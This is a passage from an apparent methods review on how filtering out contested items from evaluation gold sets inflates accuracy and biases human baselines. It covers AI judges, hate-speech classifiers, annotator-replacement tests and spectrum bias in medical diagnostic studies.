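With clinic photographs, the AI's accuracy fell steadily as the panel's agreement fell. Its accuracy on all clinic photographs was 74%, and a unanimity filter would have raised that by 8 points. With patients' photographs, the AI did slightly better when two dermatologists agreed than when all three did, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference may be due to chance. The same filter would have raised accuracy on these photographs by only about 1 point.

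Rikhye and colleagues report that the panel disagreed completely on 40.7% of the clinic cases. That share is uncertain, because the patient counts printed beside the percentages imply about 22%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracies within each group, but it does affect any calculation of how many cases a filter would remove.

### Hate speech and conversation

A filter can also change which evaluator looks best. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The first classifier learned from the majority labels and the second from the share of votes each label received. The third learned to imitate 106 individual annotators, then averaged its predictions for them.

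| Accuracy on | Majority labels | Vote proportions | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| contested posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

All three classifiers did about equally well on the full test. The third was 2.5 points ahead of the first on unanimous posts but 3.4 points behind on contested ones. With fewer than 1,000 posts in each group, differences of that size could be due to chance, but the drop from 45.4% to 24.5% on contested "offensive" posts is too large to be. A company that chose the third classifier based on a filtered test would get the one that fails most often on posts that fall between acceptable and hateful speech.

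Part of the inflation arises because the filter removes more of some categories than others. Annotators disagreed on 68% of offensive posts but only 36% of normal ones. Keeping only the unanimous posts would therefore cut the share of offensive posts, which are difficult for the classifiers, from 28% to 18%.

In the chest X-ray study, Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the most contested images, but Gemini 3 did better when all five radiologists agreed. Elangovan and colleagues treat the result on unanimous images as the reliable one, which is reasonable if the contested labels are mostly noise. In HateXplain, performance on contested offensive posts is poor enough to matter to anyone who wants a classifier to follow the majority.

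Ratings of conversation show the largest inflation in these studies. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* had AI judges and five people rate the same model-written dialogue turns. The judges' yes/no answers matched the human verdict 93% of the time when all five people agreed and 75.5% when only two did. On a five-point scale, the figures were 63% and 34%.

The paper doesn't report accuracy on all turns, but it can be estimated with the mixture formula. About 25% of the turns had unanimous votes. On the rest, the judges' accuracy lay between their accuracy on turns with two matching votes and their accuracy on turns with three or four. If the 25% applies to both kinds of judge, the yes/no judge scored 80% to 83% overall and the five-point judge 41% to 44%. Keeping only unanimous turns would have added 10 to 13 points to the yes/no judge's score and about 20 to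 the five-point judge's.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge tended to be more accurate on pairs where people agreed more strongly, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.30) and came mainly from one subset of the pairs. Human agreement can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a judge will get a particular item right.

### The inflation side by side

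This table gives accuracy in percent. For Nie and colleagues, "unanimous" means the group with the most agreement. The chest X-ray averages, the overall score for Mistral, the mammogram scores and the overall scores for conversation are calculated from published results. Differences are calculated from unrounded figures where possible.

| Evaluator and test | All items | Unanimous | Most contested | Unanimous minus all | Unanimous minus most contested |
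|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: language models of 2020 | not comparable | about 90 | about 50 | – | about 40 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: Claude 3 Sonnet, MNLI | 82 | 89 | 61 | 7 | 28 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: Claude 3 Sonnet, SNLI | 76 | 80 | 61 | 4 | 19 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: Mistral, SNLI | 59 | 59 | 54 | 0 | 5 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: radiologists, chest X-rays | 86 | 95 | 63 | 9 | 32 |
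| Elangovan and colleagues: Gemini 3, chest X-rays | 77 | 85 | 61 | 8 | 25 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: Gemini 3, support devices only | 72 | 72 | 62 | 0 | 10 |
| Elangovan and colleagues: AI system, mammograms | 56 | 58 | 42 | 2 | 16 |
| Rikhye and colleagues: AI, clinic photographs | 74 | 82 | 63 | 8 | 19 |
| Rikhye and colleagues: AI, patients' photographs | 71 | 72 | 62 | 1 | 11 |
| Muhumuza and colleagues: classifier trained on majority labels | 69 | 80 | 58 | 11 | 22 |
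| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*: yes/no judge | 80–83 | 93 | 75.5 | 10–13 | 17.5 |
| *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*: five-point judge | 41–44 | 63 | 34 | 19–22 | 29 |

Inflation over the whole collection is usually about 10 points or less, while the score gap between unanimous items and the most contested ones is often 20 points or more. As the mixture formula predicts, inflation is largest when a filter would remove most of the test, as with the five-point judge. It is small for the mammogram system, where a filter would remove only a tenth.

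The rows are not a random sample of evaluators, and researchers may be more likely to publish a breakdown when they expect a gap. "Most contested" also varies in meaning across rows, from a three-to-two vote to complete disagreement. G-Eval, whose coherence score would have fallen after filtering, also did worse on agreed items for fluency. It matched 1.1% of the unanimous labels but 7.4% of those backed by two of the three experts.

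### Reweighting a score for the cases met in use

Once a study has published accuracy by level of agreement, a reader can estimate the accuracy for a different case mix. Suppose a company uses Claude 3 Sonnet to check claims that resemble the MNLI pairs, and half of the claims it sends to the judge are of the most contested kind. If the other half divides equally between unanimous pairs and those on which four out of five annotators agree, then

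accuracy in use = 0.50 × 61% + 0.25 × 78% + 0.25 × 89% ≈ 72%

With a unanimity filter, the test would have given an accuracy of 89%, which is 17 points too high for this company. Even the accuracy on the unfiltered collection, 82%, would be 10 points too high. Keeping contested items in a test is therefore not enough if they are much rarer in the test than in use.

The result depends mainly on the share of the most contested claims. If the other half had the same proportions as in MNLI, with more than twice as many unanimous pairs as four-to-one pairs, accuracy would be about 73%. But if only 5% of the claims were among the most contested, 15% four-to-one and 80% unanimous, accuracy would be 86%, and the filtered score would be only 3 points too high.

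The 61% comes from 1,599 pairs, so its standard error is only about 1.2 points. A greater risk is that the judge does worse in use than on test items with the same level of agreement, for example if it receives only claims that confused another AI model.

### Weak labels where scores fall

These studies can't show how much worse an evaluator becomes on contested items, because the accepted answers are also less reliable there. The MNLI part of ChaosNLI contains 1,599 pairs with three-to-two votes. The most contested group in the rescoring of Claude 3 Sonnet has the same definition and the same number of pairs, so these are almost certainly the same questions. When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each pair, the majority label changed on 32% of them. A judge that always gave the larger panel's answer would therefore have matched only 68% of the original labels. Claude 3 Sonnet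 scored 61%, only seven points lower.

Doubtful labels are only part of the explanation, however. Nie and colleagues scored nine language models against both the old and the new majority labels. On the SNLI pairs, all nine scored higher with the new labels, as we would expect if some of the old labels were wrong. On the MNLI pairs, all nine scored lower. RoBERTa-large, one of the best, fell from 67% to 64%. A second panel of 100 people labelled a sample of 200 of the MNLI pairs and matched the first panel's majority on 86% of them. People could evidently reproduce the majority answer much more often than the models could.

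Claude 3 Sonnet might do better or worse than those older models when scored against the new labels. Researchers could test this without hiring annotators, since ChaosNLI is public.

The accepted answer can be even less certain when no majority exists. In the dermatology study, each panel member ranked several diagnoses, and higher-ranked diagnoses received more weight. Suppose one member ranks eczema first, one psoriasis and one ringworm, and the members who chose eczema and ringworm both rank psoriasis second. Psoriasis then gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points and becomes the accepted diagnosis, although only one dermatologist thought it most likely. This is a sensible way to combine opinions, but an AI that left psoriasis out of its top three could still be right about the patient.

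Panels of two need a rule other than majority vote, because any disagreement is a tie. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts who compared a pair of AI responses disagreed 50.1% of the time. On about half of the items, a "majority" label would therefore depend on how the researcher broke ties, and so would an evaluator's score on the contested group.

More reliable human labels can help show whether contested items are harder to judge or just have doubtful answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had 11 AI judges vote on whether a model's final answer meant the same as a reference answer. Two people independently checked 400 conversations and agreed on 97.5% of them. The AI majority matched their verdicts 99.1% of the time when the AI judges were unanimous and 94.8% when they split. Unreliable human labels can't account for much of that gap, so the split cases were harder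 for the judges. But the gap is only about 4 points, and it concerns disagreement among AI judges on a task that people found easy.

The dermatology study by Cino and colleagues also suggests that some contested cases are difficult in themselves. On the images that all their neural networks had misclassified, the dermatologists' majority diagnoses agreed with the dataset's labels at a kappa of only 0.08, compared with 0.61 on the control images. The labels did not come from this panel's votes, so the panel's disagreement can't have made them unreliable. But selecting images that the networks misclassified could also have picked out images with wrong labels.

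Questions of judgment may have no correct answer for a better panel to find. Muhumuza and colleagues studied posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive, and compared the words each annotator had highlighted as reasons for their label. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words, so they probably read the post the same way but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. If so, a classifier's 58% accuracy on contested posts measures how often it agrees with the majority, not how often it is right.

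Scoring against a majority label can also penalise an evaluator for expressing doubt. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let both people and models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch with individual annotators was that the model gave this answer and the annotator took a side. When a question divides people, this answer may be the most accurate, but it counts as an error if the majority label is one of the two sides.

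*AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Of the 369 cases it took from HealthBench, it uses 250 clear ones to measure exact-match accuracy. Another 58 lie on the boundary between two levels of urgency, and physicians disagreed substantially on the remaining 61. The benchmark keeps the full range of physicians' judgments for those 61 and scores them separately. The accuracy figure still describes only the clear cases, but readers can see how many cases it leaves out and examine how models behave on them.

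## Whether AI judges match people on contested items

An AI judge's low score on contested items is less worrying if a qualified person would score just as low. On the contested chest X-rays, the outside radiologists' accuracy fell further than Gemini 3's. Few studies allow that comparison, because it requires experts who took no part in setting the labels. Most researchers have only the panel that set them, and using that panel as the human baseline can make an AI judge look better than people on the items people find hardest.

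### The judge gets an easier target

When Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to beat people on contested MNLI pairs, it had the easier target, a pooled label. A judge gets the same advantage when researchers correlate its scores with the panel's average but the raters' scores with each other, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. If the judge's correlation with each rater is r(JH), the raters' correlation with each other is r(HH), and all raters spread their scores equally widely, then the judge's correlation with the average of n raters is

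r(judge, average) = r(JH) × √( n / (1 + (n − 1) × r(HH)) )

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five AI judges score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, which three people had also scored. On task quality, the judges correlated at 0.418 with individual raters, and the raters correlated at 0.474 with each other. When the three raters' scores were averaged, the judges' correlation with them rose to 0.519, as the formula for averaged ratings predicts, so the judges seemed to do better than the human raters.

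The judges' lead disappeared when Mukherjee and colleagues held out one rater and compared that rater and the judges with the average of the other two. They published the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the judges and 0.55 for the held-out rater.

A larger panel gives the judge a bigger advantage. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the mean of 16 experts and used the correlations between all 120 pairs of experts as the benchmark. The judge scored well above that benchmark. But if the experts' correlations with each other averaged 0.4, a judge would need a correlation of only about 0.26 with individual experts to match the benchmark.

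### The raters' own disagreement selects the items

The invented AI judge matched the majority label on 60% of the contested answers about medicines. To get a held-out human baseline, the company could leave out one pharmacist at a time and compare that pharmacist's mark with the shared mark of the other two. This method doesn't work on two-to-one splits, where the baseline is always 0%. If the company leaves out the dissenter, the other two agree on the opposite mark. If it leaves out a member of the majority, the other two disagree, so there is no shared mark to match.

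Under the coin-toss model, a fourth pharmacist would match the majority label on about 67% of the same answers. The judge does slightly worse than that, although it seems far better than the three pharmacists on the panel, who do badly only because the company selected the answers on which they disagreed. Statisticians call this double dipping, or using the same data both to select cases and to measure the result.

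The bias favours the humans on the 70 answers that all three pharmacists agreed on, because each pharmacist automatically matches the other two. A fourth pharmacist would probably disagree with them on a few.

### Three software-engineering benchmarks

He and colleagues studied both problems using published ratings of computer code and of text about code. For each benchmark, they first examined the AI judge that the original researchers had reported as the best:

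| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java and Python code | 1,163 | 3 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, which describe a change to a program | 400 | 6 | GPT-4 |
| Readability of Java code | 124 | 9 | Mistral Large |

They sorted the items into high, partial and low agreement. For code summaries, high meant that all three raters gave the same score, partial that two did, and low that all three differed. For commit messages, high meant that the highest and lowest scores were equal, partial that they were one point apart, and low that they were at least two points apart. Nine readability raters almost never agree completely, so for readability, high meant that at least five gave the median score, and low that fewer than three did.

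Let hᵢⱼ be rater j's score for item i, mᵢ the median of all the raters' scores, mᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎ the median without rater j, and xᵢ the judge's score. Using a version of Krippendorff's alpha (α) for ordered scores, He and colleagues calculate three gaps:

raw gap = α(hᵢ₁, hᵢ₂, …) − α(mᵢ, xᵢ)

matched gap = α(mᵢ₍₋ⱼ₎, hᵢⱼ) − α(mᵢ, xᵢ)

pairwise gap = average α(hᵢⱼ, hᵢₖ) − average α(hᵢⱼ, xᵢ)

The raw gap compares the raters' agreement with each other to the judge's agreement with their median. The matched gap compares each rater with the median of the others, so that people and the judge have similar targets. The pairwise gap uses no median and treats the judge as one more rater. A positive gap means that people have higher agreement than the judge.

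These are the alphas behind the raw and matched gaps. "Adequacy" is how well a summary covers the code, "what" is how well a commit message describes the change, and "why" is how well it explains the reason:

| Criterion and items | Judge | Raters with each other | Held-out rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java, all | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Adequacy, Java, low agreement (23) | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
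| Adequacy, Python, all | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Adequacy, Python, low agreement (68) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| What, all | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| What, low agreement (180) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Why, all | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Why, low agreement (200) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Readability, all | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Readability, low agreement (9) | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.40 |

Over all items, the judges trailed the held-out rater on every criterion. The gap was only 0.03 on "why", and the gap on readability could be due to chance. On the items with low agreement, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people by a wide margin. Its lead on adequacy was 0.43 in both programming languages, even with the matched baseline.

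### Putting a human in the judge's place

To test whether selection could produce that lead, He and colleagues held out one of the three human ratings of each summary and counted the summary as contested if the other two differed. They then calculated the matched gap as if the held-out rating were the AI's, and averaged the results over the three possible choices of held-out rating.

The human "judge" led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. This lead can't reflect superhuman judgment, since everyone in this comparison is human. GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python on the same summaries and against the same two ratings. It therefore agreed with the raters less than the human "judge" did, by 0.22 in Java and 0.09 in Python.

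Each commit message had six raters, enough for a split-panel control. Three raters decided which messages were contested, and the other three supplied both the human baseline and the median for scoring the judge. The researchers averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the first three. GPT-4's raw lead on contested "why" ratings was 0.24. It fell to 0.06 with the matched baseline, which is not statistically significant, and to 0.03 with the split panel. In another check, five raters selected the messages, and GPT-4 and the sixth rater were both scored against the median of those five. The human was ahead by 0.04, which is also not statistically significant.

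GPT-4 therefore seems about as good as a human rater at judging how well a contested commit message explains the reason for a change. It is clearly worse at judging how well the message describes the change itself, trailing the held-out rater by 0.20.

### Complications on agreed items

The controls also lower measured human agreement on agreed items. Six raters who all gave the same score have an alpha of 1.00 by construction. When He and colleagues let five raters choose the agreed commit messages and compared the sixth with them, human agreement was 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On readability, the same change cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which could be due to chance.

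Alpha can be misleading on items that people agree on. On the 85 messages whose "why" ratings were unanimous, GPT-4's alpha was 0.58, compared with 0.63 on the contested ones. Three newer models had even lower alphas on the unanimous messages, at 0.30, 0.04 and −0.03. He and colleagues attribute these low values to skewed scores, which can lower alpha just as they can lower kappa.

For this reason, keeping only unanimous items doesn't always raise a chance-corrected score. It would have raised GPT-4's alpha on "what" from 0.41 to 0.87 but lowered its alpha on "why" from 0.75 to 0.58. GPT-4-turbo's alpha would have risen from 0.58 to 0.63 on the adequacy of Java summaries and fallen from 0.32 to 0.18 on the conciseness of Python summaries. These changes reflect both real differences in the judge's performance and differences in how varied the scores are.

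### Newer models

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Over all items, each model was significantly below the held-out human on every criterion, in all 27 comparisons. These are some of the alphas:

| Criterion, all items | Held-out rater | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
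| Adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| What | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

On contested "why" ratings, the three models scored between 0.50 and 0.56. None exceeded the held-out rater's 0.57, though all scored above the raters' agreement with each other (0.40).

Newer models were not consistently better judges than the older ones. This may be partly because the researchers reused the original studies' prompts word for word, and prompts written for the newer models might have produced better scores. Two methods that combine several AI judgments, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, did about as well as the held-out human on readability but mostly did worse on the other tasks.

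### A score that discounts contested items

A table with several rows for each judge makes it hard to rank many judges. He and colleagues therefore propose a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which uses the average distance between ratings. For each item, let C be the distance between pairs of human raters, D the distance between the judge and the raters, and R the distance between the raters and a random scorer. The random scorer ignores the item and draws scores as often as people give them overall. Then

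weight w = R − C, or zero if that is negative

HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

A judge gets 0 if it does no better than random scoring and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to each other.

Suppose people use all five points of a scale equally often. An item with ratings of 5, 5 and 5 gets a weight of 2, and one with ratings of 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67. An item with ratings of 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, because its ratings are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60, whatever score it gives the third.

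The weights shift each benchmark towards its agreed items:

| Criterion | High agreement: items → weight | Partial | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java | 51% → 88% | 45% → 12% | 4% → 0% |
| What | 8% → 46% | 46% → 46% | 45% → 8% |
| Why | 21% → 44% | 29% → 39% | 50% → 17% |
| Readability | 48% → 88% | 45% → 12% | 7% → 0% |

This is a milder form of consensus filtering, though barely so for Java summaries. Depending on the criterion, between 4% and 34% of items get zero weight, so a judge could fail on all of them without losing points. The main advantage over a unanimity filter is that partly agreed items still count, whereas requiring unanimity would leave only 34 of the 400 commit messages for judging "what". The items also stay in the published data, and He and colleagues recommend reporting HCA alongside the results for each level of agreement.

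HCA still involves double dipping, because the same ratings set both the weights and the human reference. It gives the most weight to items on which the raters happened to agree, so a newly recruited human would probably score below 1. A judge with an HCA of 0.87, such as GPT-4 on "why", may therefore score less than 0.13 below an ordinary new rater.

HCA can also exceed 1 without the judge being better than people. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, where the raters' agreement was so weak that He and colleagues warn against ranking the judges.

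### Physicians and AI graders

On HealthBench, an AI grader agreed with physicians' labels more than the physicians agreed with each other. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, on the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed. The grader's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.698 against each physician's label. The physicians scored 0.672 against each other. Both scores used individual labels rather than an average, so the overall comparison is reasonably fair.

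However, this result provides almost no evidence about contested cases, because nearly all of the cases had only two physicians. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, any third answer matches exactly one of them. On those cases, any grader, even a coin flip, has 50% agreement with the physicians, while the physicians have 0% agreement with each other. A good grader can therefore outscore a bad one only on the cases where the two physicians agreed.

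The human baseline on those agreed cases shouldn't be 100% either. Given the physicians' disagreement rate of 22.5%, a third physician from the same pool should match any one colleague about 77.5% of the time. Since the third physician would match 50% of labels on the disputed cases, the figure on the agreed ones must be about 85.5% to produce that average. (This treats every case as having two physicians.)

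*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, found the opposite on a small subset of 52 conversations from the same data. Its graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, below the physicians' mutual agreement of 0.728. The physicians evidently agreed more on these conversations than on the full set, and the use of different graders may also explain some of the difference.

On its own Japanese cases, *JHealthBench-L* compared graders with an adjudicated gold set but used the agreement between two physicians, 0.756, as the reference line. The physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold set, which their own judgments had helped create. The bar for graders is therefore lower when it is based on the physicians' agreement with each other than when it is based on their agreement with the gold set.

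Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues made a better-matched comparison in another test, where clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical case or called them equal. They first validated their judge on the 576 pairs of answers about which all the reviewing clinicians agreed. They then returned to all 1,325 pairs with at least two reviews, and compared both the judge and each clinician with the most common verdict of the other clinicians:

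| Pairs | Judge | Held-out clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous (576) | 77.1% (κ = 0.595) | 100% by construction |
| All (1,325) | 61.6% (κ = 0.361) | 58.0% (κ = 0.309) |

The unanimity filter removed 57% of the pairs and raised the judge's measured agreement with clinicians by 15.5 points. On the unfiltered set, the judge agreed with clinicians at least as often as a typical clinician did, so much of its lower score there is due to clinicians often disagreeing with each other. The judge trailed clinicians on the unanimous pairs, so it must have led on the disputed ones, but a new clinician would probably show the same pattern. The judge's lead also depended on which models wrote the answers. On pairs involving Llama-3.3-70B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, clinicians agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them.

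*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a fourth physician to improve the baseline for a three-person panel. It compared each reviewer with the other two if they agreed, and with the fourth physician's decision if they didn't. This keeps the baseline from falling to zero on split votes but does not remove the selection bias. The dissenter is still always marked wrong, so the three reviewers would average only 67% on split items even if the fourth physician always sided with the majority. Another physician who always sided with the majority would score 100%.

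In political science, comparisons between individual coders also suggest that AI systems can match people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three doctoral students, all independently classifying texts from 14 published studies. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed more with the students and each other on texts that divided the students. The students, who were the study's authors, had partly reconstructed their instructions from the original articles, so specialists using the original instructions might agree with each other more often.

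### Tests for replacing human annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the held-out comparison into a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators the model matches, and what share the left-out annotator matches.
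3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator (ρ for the model) and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model (ρ for the annotator). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's ρ is greater than the annotator's ρ minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat for each annotator, correct for running several tests, and pass the model if it wins against at least half of them.

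Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. With experts, a model can therefore "win" even if it loses on more items than it wins, as long as the difference is convincingly below 20 points.

When the test is applied to the pharmacists, the AI judge cannot lose on a contested answer. If the left-out pharmacist belongs to the majority, the other two disagree, so the judge and the left-out pharmacist each match one of them and tie. If the left-out pharmacist is the dissenter, that pharmacist matches nobody, so the judge either wins or ties. On an agreed answer, the judge can only tie or lose, because the left-out pharmacist matches both of the others.

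Suppose each pharmacist dissents on ten answers and the judge's matches are spread evenly. The judge then loses to each pharmacist on seven of the 70 agreed answers, so it trails by 10 points on the filtered set. On the full set, it also wins on six contested answers, so it trails by 1 point. Keeping the contested answers lowers the judge's accuracy but improves its standing relative to people. With an ε of 0.2, the judge would pass on either set.

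A guesser can't lose on contested answers either. With three annotators and two options, a guesser trails the annotators by less than 20 points whenever fewer than 55% of the items are unanimous, and would pass a large enough test. Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces that threshold to 40%. Calderon and colleagues recommend a smaller ε when annotators are less reliable, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

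A later version of *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves that, for categorical answers, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority label. The test therefore rewards agreement with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. In tests of six models on ten datasets, there were two datasets on which no model passed and four on which nearly all did.

Skewed ratings were a problem here too. Experts gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores passed on this criterion, while the stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did much worse.

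*AltRA-Test* instead replaces one human answer per item with the model's and checks how much the panel's agreement falls. The default margin lets disagreement rise by at most 10%, so if three annotators have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha could fall to 0.56 and the model would still pass. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. In 49 of those, replacing a person with the model raised the panel's agreement.

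On one dataset, every model failed even though people agreed closely (alpha of 0.90), and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. One image dataset also had independent correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also swaps a model into the panel but requires the panel's agreement to stay about the same. A model that always gave the majority answer could therefore fail by making the panel too consistent. This requirement makes sense if the goal is to reproduce the differences between people, but not if it is to get the most reliable single answer.

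A pass also means little when people barely agree. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a model beat all three held-out humans on 58 items, but the humans' average kappa with each other was only 0.29. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of just 0.17 between the labels that a non-expert and a professional team gave 90 items. Every model agreed with the professionals at least that well, but neither the people nor the models reliably converged on the same labels.

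## What medical research found when borderline cases were left out

A diagnostic test can do well in validation and then prove less accurate in the clinic, because the people used to validate it often differ from those who take it later. If the validation cases are clearer than the cases met in use, the measured accuracy is too high. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with describing this error, known as spectrum bias, in 1978. Consensus filtering can cause the same error in a gold set. Medical researchers often have an advantage in studying it, because a biopsy or laboratory measurement can supply the accepted answer without a vote.

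### Why sensitivity and specificity change

Medical studies usually divide accuracy into sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the test identifies, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. For the AI judge that checks answers about medicines, sensitivity would be the share of unacceptable answers it rejects, and specificity the share of acceptable answers it accepts.

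Sensitivity is calculated only among people with the disease and specificity only among people without it, so neither has to change when the disease becomes rarer. Both do change with the mix of clear and unclear cases within each group, although in theory they are fixed properties of a test. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. If 40% of patients with the disease are at an early stage, sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%. Without the early cases, it is 95%. Specificity rises in the same way if researchers test healthy volunteers instead of people who have similar symptoms from another cause.

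Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the extreme version, in which researchers recruit patients and controls separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers still commonly use this design for the first validation of medical AI because it is convenient.

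The mix of cases can also move the two figures in opposite directions. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. Some had come for routine screening, and others had been referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. Every woman also had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

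| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity of the smear test | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease | 12.3 | 2.3 |

The last row is the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). Elie and Coste call it a "spectrum effect" when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and reserve "spectrum bias" for differences that also change the likelihood ratios. A doctor who applied the screening figure in the referral clinic would trust a positive result far too much.

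The referral clinic is like an escalation queue, because even the women without disease had already had a suspicious smear. Overall accuracy works out to 93% in screening and 80% in the clinic. Part of the gap may arise because the readers knew the patients' clinical history. When two pathologists reread the slides without that history and resolved their disagreements, specificity in the clinic rose from 60% to 77%, and the gap in overall accuracy shrank from 12 points to 7. An evaluator who knows that an item was escalated may likewise be too quick to find fault with it.

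### Antibody tests with and without borderline cases

Einhauser and colleagues deliberately introduced spectrum bias to measure its size. They used blood from a random sample of residents of Tirschenreuth, a German county, after the first wave of COVID-19. In that sample, 4,185 people had complete results from three antibody tests. The team selected 430 people who were positive on at least one test and 426 of similar age and sex who were negative on all three, then weighted the results so that these 856 people represented the full sample.

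The reference standard was a neutralization assay, which measures how far a person's serum can be diluted and still block half of the infections caused by a safer stand-in for the coronavirus. A value of 20 or more counted as positive. The staff who ran the antibody tests did not know the results of the other tests.

The team then removed the 241 people with values between 1 and 100 and rescored the tests on the remaining 615. This imitated the conditions of early 2020, when developers validated their tests on blood taken before the pandemic and on blood from patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital. The researchers fixed the range in advance and ran the analysis once, so they could not pick the range with the most striking result.

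| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all 856 people | Sensitivity, 615 clear cases | Gain in points | Developer's figure | Gain in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 2.4 | 99.5% | 0.3 |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 6.1 | 98.8% | 0.2 |
| The team's own test (IgG) | 89.2% | 98.2% | 9.0 | 96% | 0.2 |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 10.6 | 97.3% | 0.1 |

On the clear cases, each test's sensitivity came within about 2 points of its developer's figure. On the full sample, it fell short by between 2 and 12 points. The YHLO test missed 15% of the people with neutralizing antibodies in the full sample, compared with 4% of those in the filtered one. Specificity hardly changed because it was already around 99%. (The developers' specificity figures were also close to the measured ones, except that YHLO's was about 3 points lower.)

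The team also tried two tests for other types of antibody, which detected only 10% and 24% of the positive people. Filtering raised these figures to 17% and 32%, still far too low for either test to look good.

The published percentages imply that about 43% of the people with neutralizing antibodies were in the removed range. By the mixture formula, the YHLO test must have detected about 71% of those people, compared with 96% of the people with higher values. For the Roche spike test, the figures are about 94% and 99.5%. The filter therefore hid a large difference between the tests. It also reversed the order of the two best tests, because the nucleoprotein test scored slightly higher on the clear cases, apparently by one person.

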